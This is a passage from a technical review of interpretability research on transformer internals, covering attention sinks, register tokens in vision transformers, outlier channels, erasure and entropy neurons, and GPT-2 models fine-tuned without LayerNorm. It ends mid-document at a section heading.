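These results show that the answer can be read from the channel, but not that the model uses the channel to reach it. Rudman and colleagues took the readings from the representation of the whole sentence, after most of the network's computation, and fine-tuning had trained that representation to separate the two answers. The answer could also be read from many other channels. In BERT, reading it from the most variable channel lowered accuracy on the question-answering task by 22.7%, while reading it from the fifth most variable lowered accuracy by only 0.56%. A channel's accuracy rose with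 its variance, so outlier dimensions may be easy to read simply because they vary most.

The ablations in BERT come closer to showing that the model uses these channels. In fine-tuned models, zeroing channel 308 lowered scores by 23.4 points on rating sentence similarity but only 2.2 on judging grammar. Zeroing channel 381 lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2 points respectively. On Barez and colleagues' measure of specificity, channel 308 scores about 0.46 for sentence similarity, whereas equal damage to all nine test scores would give 0.11. Removing a part that only keeps the network running should damage the scores more evenly, although some tasks could be more sensitive to scale than others.

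A channel can also do both jobs if its average value sets the scale while its variation around that average carries information about the sentence. Rudman and colleagues define outliers by variance and Dettmers and colleagues by magnitude, so the two definitions may pick out different channels. To separate the roles, one could replace the channel with its average in a fine-tuned model while holding the normalization divisor at its original value. If accuracy fell, the model would be using the channel's variation as content. If accuracy stayed the same, the information would be readable from the channel but unnecessary for the answer.

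## Register tokens, and sinks that carry information

A network can hold information it never uses, in whole tokens as well as in single channels. The best-studied cases are in vision transformers, whose tokens are patches of an image. Most of these models also have a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. Every token can attend to every other, so any patch, unlike the first token of a language model, can collect information from the entire input.

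### What high-norm patches lose and gain

Darcet and colleagues started from the observation that LOST, a method for finding objects without labelled examples, works well with the image model DINO but poorly with its stronger successor, DINOv2. Only DINOv2 has the oversized patch vectors. Most of its final patch vectors have a length, or norm, below 100, but 2.37% have a norm above 150. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, the high-norm patches stand out from about layer 15 onwards, and they appear only after the first third of training. Of the six model sizes, only the three largest have them.

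These patches closely resemble their neighbours, so the network can overwrite their content without losing much information. To find out what they still contain, the researchers trained linear probes, simple models that predict a property from a single vector. The probes identified the position of 41.7% of ordinary patches but only 22.8% of high-norm patches. They also reconstructed the pixels of high-norm patches less accurately, with an error of 25.2, compared with 18.4 for ordinary patches.

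Classifying the whole image from one patch was more accurate with a high-norm patch than with an ordinary one. On car photographs, accuracy was 85.2% with a high-norm patch and 10.8% with an ordinary one. On flowers, it was 99.6% and 59.5%. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, a standard collection of images of 1,000 kinds of object, where accuracy was 69.0% with a high-norm patch, 65.8% with an ordinary one and 86.0% with the class token.

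The probes support Darcet and colleagues' view that the network uses these patches as scratch space, at least for storage. They do not show that later layers retrieve anything.

Register tokens worked in all three kinds of model the researchers tried. A single register was enough to clear the visible artifacts, but they used four in their other experiments. With registers, LOST's score on one standard test rose from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 for DeiT-III, a model trained on labelled images. The score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, for OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Other abilities changed little. For example, DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy went from 84.3% to 84.8%.

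### Moving the patches with a few neurons

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high-norm patches to their source. In a base-sized OpenCLIP model, the large norms appear right after the feed-forward block of layer 6, and the class token's attention concentrates on the same patches immediately afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that block are very active at these patches whatever the image, and the researchers call them register neurons. To find them automatically, they average each early-layer neuron's activation over the high-norm positions in many images and keep the ten neurons with the highest averages.

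They then moved the outliers by copying each register neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and setting its activation everywhere else to zero. The chosen patch acquired a large norm and drew the class token's attention, while the original outliers disappeared. The same edit to random neurons had little effect. The method works for any arrangement of patches, including a heart shape. A patch's content may determine whether the neurons normally fire there, but their firing is enough to make it a sink. This is much like the process in Llama-style models, where a few neurons in one feed-forward block write the massive activations.

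Jiang and colleagues also added an extra token of zeros to the input and moved the neurons' activity there, without retraining the network. The image patches no longer had outliers, and DINOv2's score for labelling image regions rose from 48.2 to 49.1, matching a version trained with registers. But setting the neurons to zero everywhere lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. This suggests that the network needs the large values, but not in any particular patch.

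The added token also held information about the image. In DINOv2, a probe on it reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as a probe on the original high-norm patches. A probe on a trained register reached 83.1%, and one on an ordinary patch from the centre of the image reached 73.3%. Since the added token started as zeros, everything it held about the image must have reached it through attention. The model therefore does not need a redundant patch to overwrite in order to store this information. Any token that the register neurons select seems to collect information about the whole image.

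### Which claims hold in other models

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiments in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and extended them to other architectures. They confirmed nearly all the original claims for the largest DINOv2 model, but found that several did not generalize.

Darcet and colleagues had treated high-norm patches and bright spots in the attention map as the same thing. In the second-largest public DINOv2 model, the replication found patches with ordinary norms that dominate the attention map. Sinks and extreme activations therefore don't always occur together in vision models, just as they don't in language models. High-norm patches also occur in small models, including small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, and the base-sized OpenCLIP has at least as many as a much larger one.

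The table gives ImageNet accuracy from a single patch. Swin and PVT are hierarchical models, which process the image at several resolutions.

| Model | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT-III, medium | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| Swin, small | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| PVT, b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

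The replication counted the top 2% of patches by norm in each model as "high-norm", so every model has such patches by definition. The small DINOv2 has no real outliers, which explains why its two figures are so close. In PVT the advantage is reversed. A probe could identify the position of PVT's high-norm patches with 100% accuracy, which would happen if they always fell in the same place.

The loss of local information is less general than the gain in global information. In OpenCLIP, the probe did slightly better on high-norm patches, identifying the exact position of 8.2% of them and 6.8% of ordinary patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues still count this model as supporting the original claim, because the probe's predictions for high-norm patches were further off on average. But that comparison means little, because those predictions were also further off than always predicting the centre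 of the image.

Registers again improved DINOv2 slightly, by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points on ImageNet at all four sizes. Giving a classifier the registers in addition to the class token and the average patch changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points, and lowered it in two of three models. Any information the registers hold about an image's class seems to be in the other tokens already.

### No-op and broadcast sinks

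A probe reads a token's residual vector, but other tokens receive only what each head's value matrix extracts from that vector. A token can therefore hold a lot of information and pass none of it on. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) look at the values instead, and distinguish two kinds of sink that produce the same vertical stripe in an attention map. One is the familiar no-op, whose value is close to zero. The other is a broadcast, whose value has an ordinary length, so the head adds roughly the same vector to every token that attends to the sink.

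The no-op case comes with a bound. Suppose that a head gives the sink $s$ at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention from a certain set of positions, and that its output at those positions is never longer than $\delta$. Let $V_{\max}$ be the length of the longest value vector. The other tokens share at most $\varepsilon$ of the attention, so together they contribute a vector no longer than $\varepsilon V_{\max}$. The sink's own contribution can exceed the total output by at most that much, which gives

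$$\lVert v_s\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If the sink gets 95% of the attention, the longest value has length 1, and the output has length at most 0.05, then the sink's value has length at most about 0.105. A head that attends this strongly to one token can produce a near-zero output only if that token's value is small, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a large one. The bound is useful only for strong sinks, since at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it allows the sink's value to be as long as the longest value.

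For a broadcast, the output at position $i$ is approximately $a_{is}v_s$, where $a_{is}$ is the attention weight. If the outputs are stacked as the rows of a matrix $O$, all the rows are multiples of a single vector, so the matrix has a rank of about one. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank,

$$\mathrm{sr}(O) = \frac{\lVert O\rVert_F^2}{\lVert O\rVert_2^2},$$

the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It equals one when all the rows are parallel. When every position gives the sink the same weight, the addition leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, so a broadcast need not cause the over-mixing that Barbero and colleagues describe.

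Two toy tasks show each mechanism in isolation. In the no-op task, a single head must leave some tokens unchanged and erase others. Tokens that needed no change gave 99.3% of their attention to a dedicated token at the start, while tokens to be erased gave it 1.2%. After the output projection, the dedicated token's value vector was about 1/125 as long as the others. Sinks also formed in a related version of the task where the head only had to weaken its output, not silence it. This suggests that sinks can form without a requirement as strict as the one in Ran-Milo's theorem.

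In the broadcast task, a two-layer model must find one particular token in each sequence and add a rotated copy of it to all the others. The table shows the mean squared error after changes to the sink. For the broadcast task, the changes apply to the second layer, and the last column compares the output with the correct output if the copied content had come from another sequence.

| Change to the sink | No-op task | Broadcast task | Broadcast task, other sequence's content |
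|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 1.914 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.019 | 3.073 | 3.150 |
| Use the sink's value from another sequence | 0.019 | 1.949 | 0.230 |
| Use an ordinary token's value from another sequence | 0.500 | 2.013 | 2.123 |
| Remove all attention to it | 0.144 | 2.269 | 2.332 |

The no-op sink's value can be zero without consequence, but the head's attention still has to go somewhere. In the broadcast task, replacing the sink's value with one from another sequence makes the model add that sequence's content to every token, so the value carries the content itself. In the first layer, setting the sink's value to zero raised the error even more, to 4.365, but swapping the value between sequences transferred almost none of the content. Ablation alone would have wrongly suggested that both layers carry the content.

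### The two kinds in trained vision models

Fesser and colleagues then looked for both kinds in the largest DINOv2 model. In the early and middle layers, they found a cluster of sinks whose values are less than a fifth of the usual length. In the deeper layers, they found another cluster whose values are of ordinary length and whose updates have a stable rank close to one. The sink is mostly the class token in early layers and a patch in later ones. In the version with registers, the registers take over most of this attention, and the same two clusters appear among them. Most register sinks are no-ops and a smaller group broadcasts, so registers evidently move the sinks without changing what they do.

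The researchers checked the two labels by intervening on the sinks and measuring how far the final patch vectors moved. For no-op sinks, the vectors hardly moved when the researchers set the sink's value to zero or replaced it with the head's average sink value or the sink's value from another image. They moved much more when the researchers inserted an ordinary token's value or removed the attention to the sink. The toy task showed the same pattern.

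For broadcast sinks, setting the value to zero or removing the attention changed the patches substantially, so the network depends on the sinks' contribution. But replacing the value with the head's average, or with the value from another image, had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. In the heads tested, the broadcast vector was largely the same for every image. These sinks behave more like a constant that the network adds to its patches than like the toy model's messenger. This result largely supports Sun and colleagues' 2024 proposal that registers work as fixed biases.

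The counts depend heavily on the definition. Fesser and colleagues trained a 24-layer model and counted a head as having a sink if at least 90% of positions gave one token at least half of their attention. They classed a sink as a no-op if the length of its value was at most 0.2 times the average for the other values, and as a broadcast if it was at least 0.5 times that average. The model had 0.25 no-op sinks and 0.09 broadcast sinks per image, and about another 0.11 that fell between the cutoffs, for a total of less than one sink per image across 368 heads. Adding a gate to each head made broadcast sinks far more common. When the rule required every position to give the token at least half of its attention, at most 0.02 no-op sinks per image remained. An attention threshold this loose makes the bound on the sink's value uninformative, so the labels depend entirely on the measured lengths.

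### What registers store

If the broadcast vector barely changes from image to image, the information that probes find in registers and high-norm patches needs another explanation. Two studies in October 2026 examined this information more closely.

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained two sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few learned directions, or dictionary features. One was for the registers of a small DINOv2 model and the other for the high-norm patches of the same model without registers, both at layer 8. The register features mostly corresponded to kinds of object, and the high-norm patch features to background and texture. Removing the five most active register features reduced the similarity of the final patch vectors to their original values by 48.17%, compared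 with 0.31% for the five most active high-norm patch features.

The comparison behind this apparently large difference in function has serious problems. Removing the five least active register features did almost as much damage (47.05%), so what the features represent can hardly explain the result. The autoencoders also reproduced the original vectors poorly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.63, and replacing a register with such a rough copy may cause most of the damage by itself. The model was also the small DINOv2, and both Darcet and colleagues and the replication found no real outliers at that size. The "high-norm" patches were therefore the top 2.37% of an ordinary range, and their association with texture is weak evidence about the outliers in larger models.

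In a simpler and more informative experiment from the same study, replacing one of the four registers with an average barely changed the patches, but replacing a second abruptly cut their similarity by about half. This seems to count against Varma and colleagues' suggestion that registers do the same stabilizing job for every image, because if registers hardly varied between images, replacing them with their averages should do no harm.

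Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, give better evidence that registers vary with the image. They trained decoders to rebuild images from the outputs of DINOv2 and DINOv3, using the patches alone or the patches and four registers. Adding the registers lowered the pixel error by about 3% and helped most with overall colour. A linear probe on all the patches explained 57.3% of the variation in average colour between images, and adding the registers raised this to 66.3%.

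The researchers then kept the patches fixed and changed only the registers. Using registers from a recoloured copy of an image moved the output's average colour towards the copy's. When the researchers gradually replaced an image's registers with those of an unrelated scene, the output's brightness shifted towards that scene's in 19 of 20 cases. A decoder that received only the registers recovered some colour and texture but lost most of the objects.

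Registers end up holding information about the particular image, while the vector that sinks broadcast inside the encoder is mostly constant across images. These findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Drexlin and colleagues trained a decoder to extract what a register contains after the last layer. Fesser and colleagues replaced a sink's value with one from another image and measured how much the network's own patches changed. A register could collect information about colour and lighting from the patches without passing much of it back. However, the experiments used different models, and small differences in a broadcast vector could matter for some tasks.

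### Tags in language models

A language model's first token attends only to itself, so any vector it passes to later tokens must be nearly constant across inputs. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in two models that process images and text.

They then changed this by letting the first token attend to everything after it, at one layer, while the model processed the prompt. The token's vector could then be matched to the right prompt among 500 up to 68% of the time in one model and 97% in the other. Later tokens also attended to it less, by 2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. This fits the no-op account, but the edit also alters the token's key, which could weaken the sink by itself. Average accuracy was 0.3 to 3.6 points higher than with the best alternative method, with the layer chosen separately for each model and task. The first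 token can therefore carry a summary of the prompt after this edit, but an unedited model does not use it that way.

Sinks later in the text don't have this limit. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, accept that the first token works as a bias or a no-op, but propose a different role for later sinks. In their "catch, tag, release" account, a sink attracts the attention of a group of tokens. The head then adds the sink's value to each of them, which marks them as a group. The marked tokens continue through the residual stream, where later layers can use the mark.

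They prove that the mechanism can work on a simple task, in which a two-layer model must average the numbers that follow a separator. Each number $x_i$ enters as the vector $(x_i, -1)$ and the separator as $(0, -s)$, with $s$ very large. In the first layer, a number $x_i$ after the separator has an attention score of $s$ with the separator and only $x_ix_k + 1$ with any other number $x_k$, so nearly all its attention goes to the separator. The head's value matrix discards the first entry of the separator's vector and reverses the sign of the second, so the head adds $(0, s)$ to the number's vector. Numbers before the separator cannot attend to it and end with a second entry of zero. The separator's second entry also ends near zero, because the same addition cancels its $-s$. The second layer then gives equal weight to every token with a large second entry and outputs the average of their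 first entries.

In this construction, the sink has a very large value that the task depends on, so attending to it is far from a no-op. The paper concludes that averaging requires the mechanism, but the theorem only gives one set of weights that works, and others may exist.

The evidence from a real model, Phi-3 Medium, is suggestive. One head in layer 3 has two sinks, and its outputs fall into two groups according to which sink each token attends to. Layer 17 shows a similar grouping. The researchers also compressed the model by half in three ways. Two destroyed some later sinks, while the third preserved them. All three compressed versions answered test questions about equally well without examples, but the version with intact sinks benefited more from worked examples in the prompt, where keeping the examples apart should help. However, the compression methods change much more than the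 sinks. A direct test would remove the mark from the tagged tokens and change nothing else.

### Borrowed sinks in multimodal models

A vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder to a language model as a series of image tokens, some of which often become sinks. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found that whether these sinks form depends largely on the language model, rather than on high-norm patches carried over from the encoder. They defined a visual sink as an image token that gets at least 100 times an equal share of the attention on the image and lies outside the object the question is about. Visual sinks take 2% of the attention on the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which has the same image encoder but a different language model.

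Across ten models, the best sign of a visual sink was a key pointing in the same direction as the text sink's key, after subtracting the average image key from both. This measure separated visual sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models that had such sinks. The usual criterion, the norm of the residual vector, failed in some model families. The alignment is also enough to create sinks. In four models, the researchers gave eight randomly chosen image tokens the text sink's key, and those tokens drew 91% to 97% of the attention on the image. Tokens given random keys of the same length drew at most 9%.

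To remove the visual sinks, they shifted each sink's key along this direction until it matched a typical image key. In the same four models, the attention mostly returned to the text sink instead of spreading over the image. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and the predicted probabilities of the first output token barely changed. Before the edit, the visual sinks had received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output, because their values were small. These visual sinks are no-ops that substitute for the text sink the language model already has.

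The Gemma 4 models are the exception. Most of their layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, and a large image in the prompt puts the text sink outside that window. In these layers, a few image tokens take 63% to 81% of the attention on the image. When the researchers shrank the image so that the whole prompt fitted in the window, a third to a half of the attention from the question tokens moved back to the text. Yet these substitute sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, they dominate the output of their layers, and editing their keys noticeably changed the models' predictions. This resembles the division between no-op and broadcast sinks in vision transformers, although the researchers did not test whether the information Gemma's sinks pass on is specific to the image.

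### Whether sinks do task work

There is good evidence that sinks with near-zero values do no task work. In toy models, vision transformers and most of the multimodal models, erasing or swapping such a sink's contribution had almost no effect. The token can still be useful, because a head may need to attend to something that carries no information about the input.

The claim is wrong about broadcast sinks if it means that their contribution can be removed. But a contribution can be necessary without carrying information about the input. A broadcast vector that is the same for every image meets the constancy condition for housekeeping and belongs with the massive activations. A broadcast vector would fail that condition only if its variation between images mattered, and the swaps in DINOv2 suggest that this variation matters little.

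However, a sink whose value is constant can still carry information. In the averaging task, the separator adds the same vector in every sequence, and the information lies in which tokens receive it. Swapping the sink's value between sequences would change nothing, so Fesser and colleagues' test would classify the contribution as constant, even though the model could not solve the task without it. Their rule for counting sinks would often miss such a case anyway, because it requires 90% of positions to attend to the same token, and a tag that reaches nearly every token distinguishes very few of them. An experiment to detect tags would need to keep the sink's value fixed and change which tokens attend to it.

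## Neurons that switch heads off, clear space and set confidence

If an attention head is dormant on some inputs and active on others, something earlier in the network must control the change. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found neurons in GPT-2 that raise or lower a later head's attention to the BOS token, and others that regulate the model's confidence. Other researchers have looked for components that erase what earlier layers wrote.

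### Switching a head off

When a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of its output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, which changes the queries that later heads compute with their matrices $W_Q$. Gurnee and colleagues scored each pair of neuron and head by

$$h = (w_{\text{out}} W_Q)\cdot k_{\text{BOS}},$$

with $w_{\text{out}}$ scaled to length one. If $h$ is positive, firing raises the attention score of BOS. Suppose that BOS has half of a head's attention and its score rises by 2. Its weight becomes $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$, and the other tokens' share falls from 0.5 to 0.12. In GPT-2 Medium, BOS contributes little itself. In the median head, its output vector is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so the head's output shrinks to roughly a quarter.

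The score $h$ ignores the other keys, so a neuron that raised every token's attention score equally could have a large $h$ and no effect. The researchers therefore also used path ablation, which removes a neuron's contribution from one head's input but not from the rest of the network. They applied it to neuron 3594 in layer 4, the highest-scoring neuron in that layer for head 0 of layer 5. Without the neuron's positive activations, the head attended less to BOS and the norm of its output grew. They give five more examples of neurons that switch heads off or on. These tests measured only attention and output norm, so they show that the neurons control the heads but not how much the model's predictions depend on that control.

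These neurons clearly act on routing, but their contribution varies with the input, since a switch is useful only if its setting changes. A neuron that turned a head off on prose and left it on for code would carry information about the text, even if the network used that information only for routing.

### Erasing what earlier layers wrote

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that space in the residual stream is scarce. A feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels, so halfway through a 50-layer model there are 100 neurons per channel in the earlier layers and 100 in the later ones. They had seen "hints" that some neurons and heads do "memory management", clearing space by writing the negative of what is already there.

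A neuron that did this would have opposite input and output weights. If $w$ is a direction of length one, the neuron's effect on the stream, ignoring normalization, would be

$$x' = x - c\,\max(0,\, w\cdot x)\,w .$$

With $c = 1$, the neuron removes any positive component along $w$ and leaves every other direction unchanged. A head could do the same by attending to the current position and writing back a negated copy. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that such weights might delete information only under certain conditions, in which case the deletion would be part of a particular computation.

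Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons of this shape in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Nearly all the neurons that fire on most tokens have input and output weights in almost opposite directions. Their frequent firing suggests that they clear space routinely rather than delete information only under certain conditions. However, these neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the network, where few blocks have written anything yet. They might be clearing parts of the token's starting vector, but the researchers list the pattern as unexplained.

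The pattern is different in newer models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the weights of 12 models with gated feed-forward blocks, including some from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The median cosine similarity between a neuron's input and output weights was positive in the early and middle layers and turned negative only near the end. Most neurons in the middle layers therefore seem to strengthen or extend what they detect, and neurons that oppose what they detect are more common just before the prediction.

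Opposing weights do not always erase a direction. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has weights that suggest it removes the direction for the word "again", but it strengthens that direction when "again" is weakly present. A gated neuron multiplies two readings of its input after applying a function, SiLU, to one of them. SiLU gives small negative outputs for small negative inputs. When "again" is weakly present, the reading passed to SiLU is slightly negative, which flips the sign of the neuron's output. Gerstner and Schütze did not run ablations, so their results describe what the weights could do more than what the neurons contribute.

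The clearest test of erasure comes from attention heads in a small model. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied GELU-4L, a model with four layers numbered 0 to 3. They tracked how much of a component's output $b$ remained in the stream $a$ with the ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 when all of $b$ is present and 0 when none is. For head 2 of layer 0, the ratio stayed near 1 through layer 1 and then fell to 0.12 after the attention block of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the earlier head's output.

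To check that these six heads were responding to the earlier head, the researchers subtracted that head's output from the input to their value vectors. The six heads then mostly stopped erasing, and the ratio after the block was 0.91. This suggests that they respond to the earlier head's output rather than simply adding a fixed vector that points the other way.

Janiak and colleagues define erasure as a sequence in which one component writes information, others use it, and a later one removes it. Their experiments show the writing and the removal, but do not identify a component that uses the information in between or one that later writes to the cleared directions. It therefore remains a conjecture that the heads erase information to free space.

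### Credit for output that later heads remove

Erasure causes a problem for direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the unembedding vectors of candidate tokens as if that output reached the end of the network intact. If later heads remove the output, the method still credits the component that wrote it and assigns opposite credit to the heads that removed it.

Janiak and colleagues measured the credit for the writing head and for the erasing heads on 30 texts, using the difference between the logits of the model's top two predictions. The two credits had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the writing head's apparent contribution.

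They then built prompts that made the error easy to see. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly preferred "bottom" to "top", and direct logit attribution attributed part of that preference to the writing head. But this attribution hardly changed when the researchers replaced the head's input with input from 300 unrelated texts, whereas the same replacement strongly affected four other heads with high attributions. The writing head was therefore not using the prompt to find the answer.

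Janiak and colleagues chose "bottom" and three other answers because those tokens' unembedding vectors aligned with the head's output. The prompts therefore show that the error can happen but don't measure how often it does. The evidence also comes from only one head in one small model. They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking the results with activation patching, which includes the effects of later components.

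### Changing confidence without changing the answer

Direct logit attribution also misses neurons that work through the final normalization. Gurnee and colleagues found one while looking at neurons with large weights, which presumably do something useful because their weights stay large despite weight decay. Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had the 15th largest weights in the model, but its direct effect on the logits varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron.

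The explanation is that the neuron writes in directions that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ almost ignores. Split the final vector into a part $s$ that affects the logits and a part $u$ that does not. Leaving out details such as the subtraction of the mean, the logits are

$$z \approx \frac{W_U\, s}{\mathrm{RMS}(s+u)} .$$

A larger $u$ raises the divisor and shrinks every logit by the same factor. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give three tokens probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Doubling the divisor halves the logits and gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The tokens stay in the same order, but the prediction is less confident. Such neurons are called entropy neurons because entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability.

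When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron at higher values, entropy usually rose while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. A neuron one layer earlier writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers entropy.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that six entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small write almost entirely in directions that have almost no effect on the 50,257 logits. The model has 768 channels, and a singular value decomposition of its unembedding matrix shows about a dozen such directions. Cancedda had already linked the low end of the singular value spectrum to attention sinks.

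### Holding the normalization fixed

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average in two ways. Let $x$ be the final vector, $x'$ the vector after the replacement, $\sigma$ the divisor in the final normalization, and $\mathcal L$ the loss computed from the normalized vector. The total and direct effects are

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\mathcal L\Big(\tfrac{x}{\sigma(x)}\Big) - \mathcal L\Big(\tfrac{x'}{\sigma(x')}\Big)\Big|, \qquad
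\mathrm{DE} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\mathcal L\Big(\tfrac{x}{\sigma(x)}\Big) - \mathcal L\Big(\tfrac{x'}{\sigma(x)}\Big)\Big| .$$

The direct effect is measured with the divisor held at its original value, so any difference between the direct and total effects must come from the normalization. In GPT-2 Small, the two effects were about equal for 100 random neurons, but the direct effect was much smaller than the total for the six entropy neurons.

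The quantity $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ estimates the share of a neuron's effect that passes through the normalization. For entropy neurons, it was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. The estimate is inexact because both terms average absolute changes, and the effects through and around the normalization can partly cancel. Still, the figures suggest that much of these neurons' effect in Pythia and Gemma bypasses the normalization.

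Stolfo and colleagues also studied the neurons on ordinary text. They capped the activation of the strongest one in GPT-2 Small at its average value. The loss fell slightly where the model was right and rose sharply where it was confidently wrong. The neuron therefore limits the loss from confident errors but slightly increases the loss on correct predictions.

Repeated text is a clear example, because a model can become very confident that a repetition will continue. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. When they limited the same neuron to its average activation from the first half, entropy in the second half fell by up to 70%. When they switched off three induction heads by forcing all their attention onto BOS, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level before the repetition, so the neuron evidently responds to a signal that depends on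 these heads.

Two later studies test how far this account extends. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined cases where a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Setting entropy neurons to their average activations changed whether the model relied on the prompt or its training more often than doing the same to random neurons. Rescaling alone cannot change the top-ranked token, because dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order. If the models always gave their top-ranked token, the neurons' direct effects must have mattered too.

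*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the additional training that turns them into assistants. Largely the same entropy neurons appeared in both versions, with similar weights, so the paper concludes that these neurons cannot explain why the versions differ in confidence. But neurons with the same weights can fire differently when earlier layers have changed, and comparing weights would not detect that.

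### Models without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons depend on normalization, removing it should disable them. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, first removed it from GPT-2 Small with 500 million tokens of further training. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the divisor, which varies from token to token, with a fixed average. Replacing every divisor at once ruined the model, so they converted one normalization step at a time and let the model adapt after each. They also added a loss term to make vectors at different positions more similar in length.

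The final models predicted text almost as well as before. Their loss on a filtered collection of texts was higher than the best comparison model's by 0.09 for GPT-2 Small and 0.03 for the largest model. Training for longer did not close the gap.

With a fixed divisor, direct logit attribution gives a component's direct effect exactly. In the original GPT-2 Small, its average error for attention heads was 49% of the average effect. In the model with the fixed divisor, the first token's vector was no longer extremely long, but the attention sink only weakened, with the share of sink heads falling from 55.3% to 45.3%.

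The entropy neurons stopped working in the model without LayerNorm, as expected from their mechanism. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the three strongest ones in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, the loss rose in the original model but did not change in the model without LayerNorm. Some of this difference may come from the extra training, since ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the neurons. Even so, using a fixed divisor removes the main way they affect the logits.

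The converted models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 (inferred from the reported confidence interval) to 0.034. The researchers doubt that the loss of entropy neurons explains all of the overconfidence.

The largest model failed badly on three of 10,000 unfiltered texts. The three texts contained characters missing from its fine-tuning data, and the loss on some individual tokens reached hundreds of thousands. Normalization ordinarily prevents such large losses because it fixes the length of the final vector, which limits how large the logits can become, whereas dividing by a fixed number leaves them without that limit.

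Baroni and colleagues show that a model can learn to do without LayerNorm on most text. But the original GPT-2 still uses LayerNorm to regulate confidence, so their conclusion that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling" is too strong.

### Whether confidence is housekeeping

Entropy neurons meet one condition of the working test for housekeeping because they act on scale. They fail the constancy condition because replacing their activations with averages changes the loss. Nobody has measured how much the harm from removing them varies across tasks.

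A more basic objection is also that a language model's task is to assign probabilities, and a good probability depends on how likely the model is to be right. In the example with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the loss is 0.14 if the first token is correct and 4.14 if the third is. Halving the logits changes these losses to 0.41 and 2.41. If only those two outcomes are possible, the sharper prediction is better when the first token is correct more than about 87% of the time, and otherwise the flatter one is better. A neuron that sharpens or flattens the prediction in the right contexts is using information about the text to improve it.

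An explanation of why GPT-2 ranks one token first can often omit entropy neurons, but an explanation of the probability it assigns must include them. Scale and content are not fully separate, because some neurons regulate confidence by changing the scores of particular tokens. Stolfo and colleagues found that these "token frequency neurons" move the logits towards or away from the overall frequency of each token.

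## What changes when the architecture does the housekeeping

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 disabled the neurons that worked through it. Other experiments add something to the architecture instead. If part of a network exists to meet some need, a model with another way to meet that need should not develop that part. Most of this work concerns attention sinks, which on the no-op account let a head contribute almost nothing. Two changes to attention give heads this ability directly, and each is now used in a large open model. GPT-OSS adds a term to the denominator of softmax, and Qwen3-Next adds a gate to each head's output.

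### Two ways to output almost nothing

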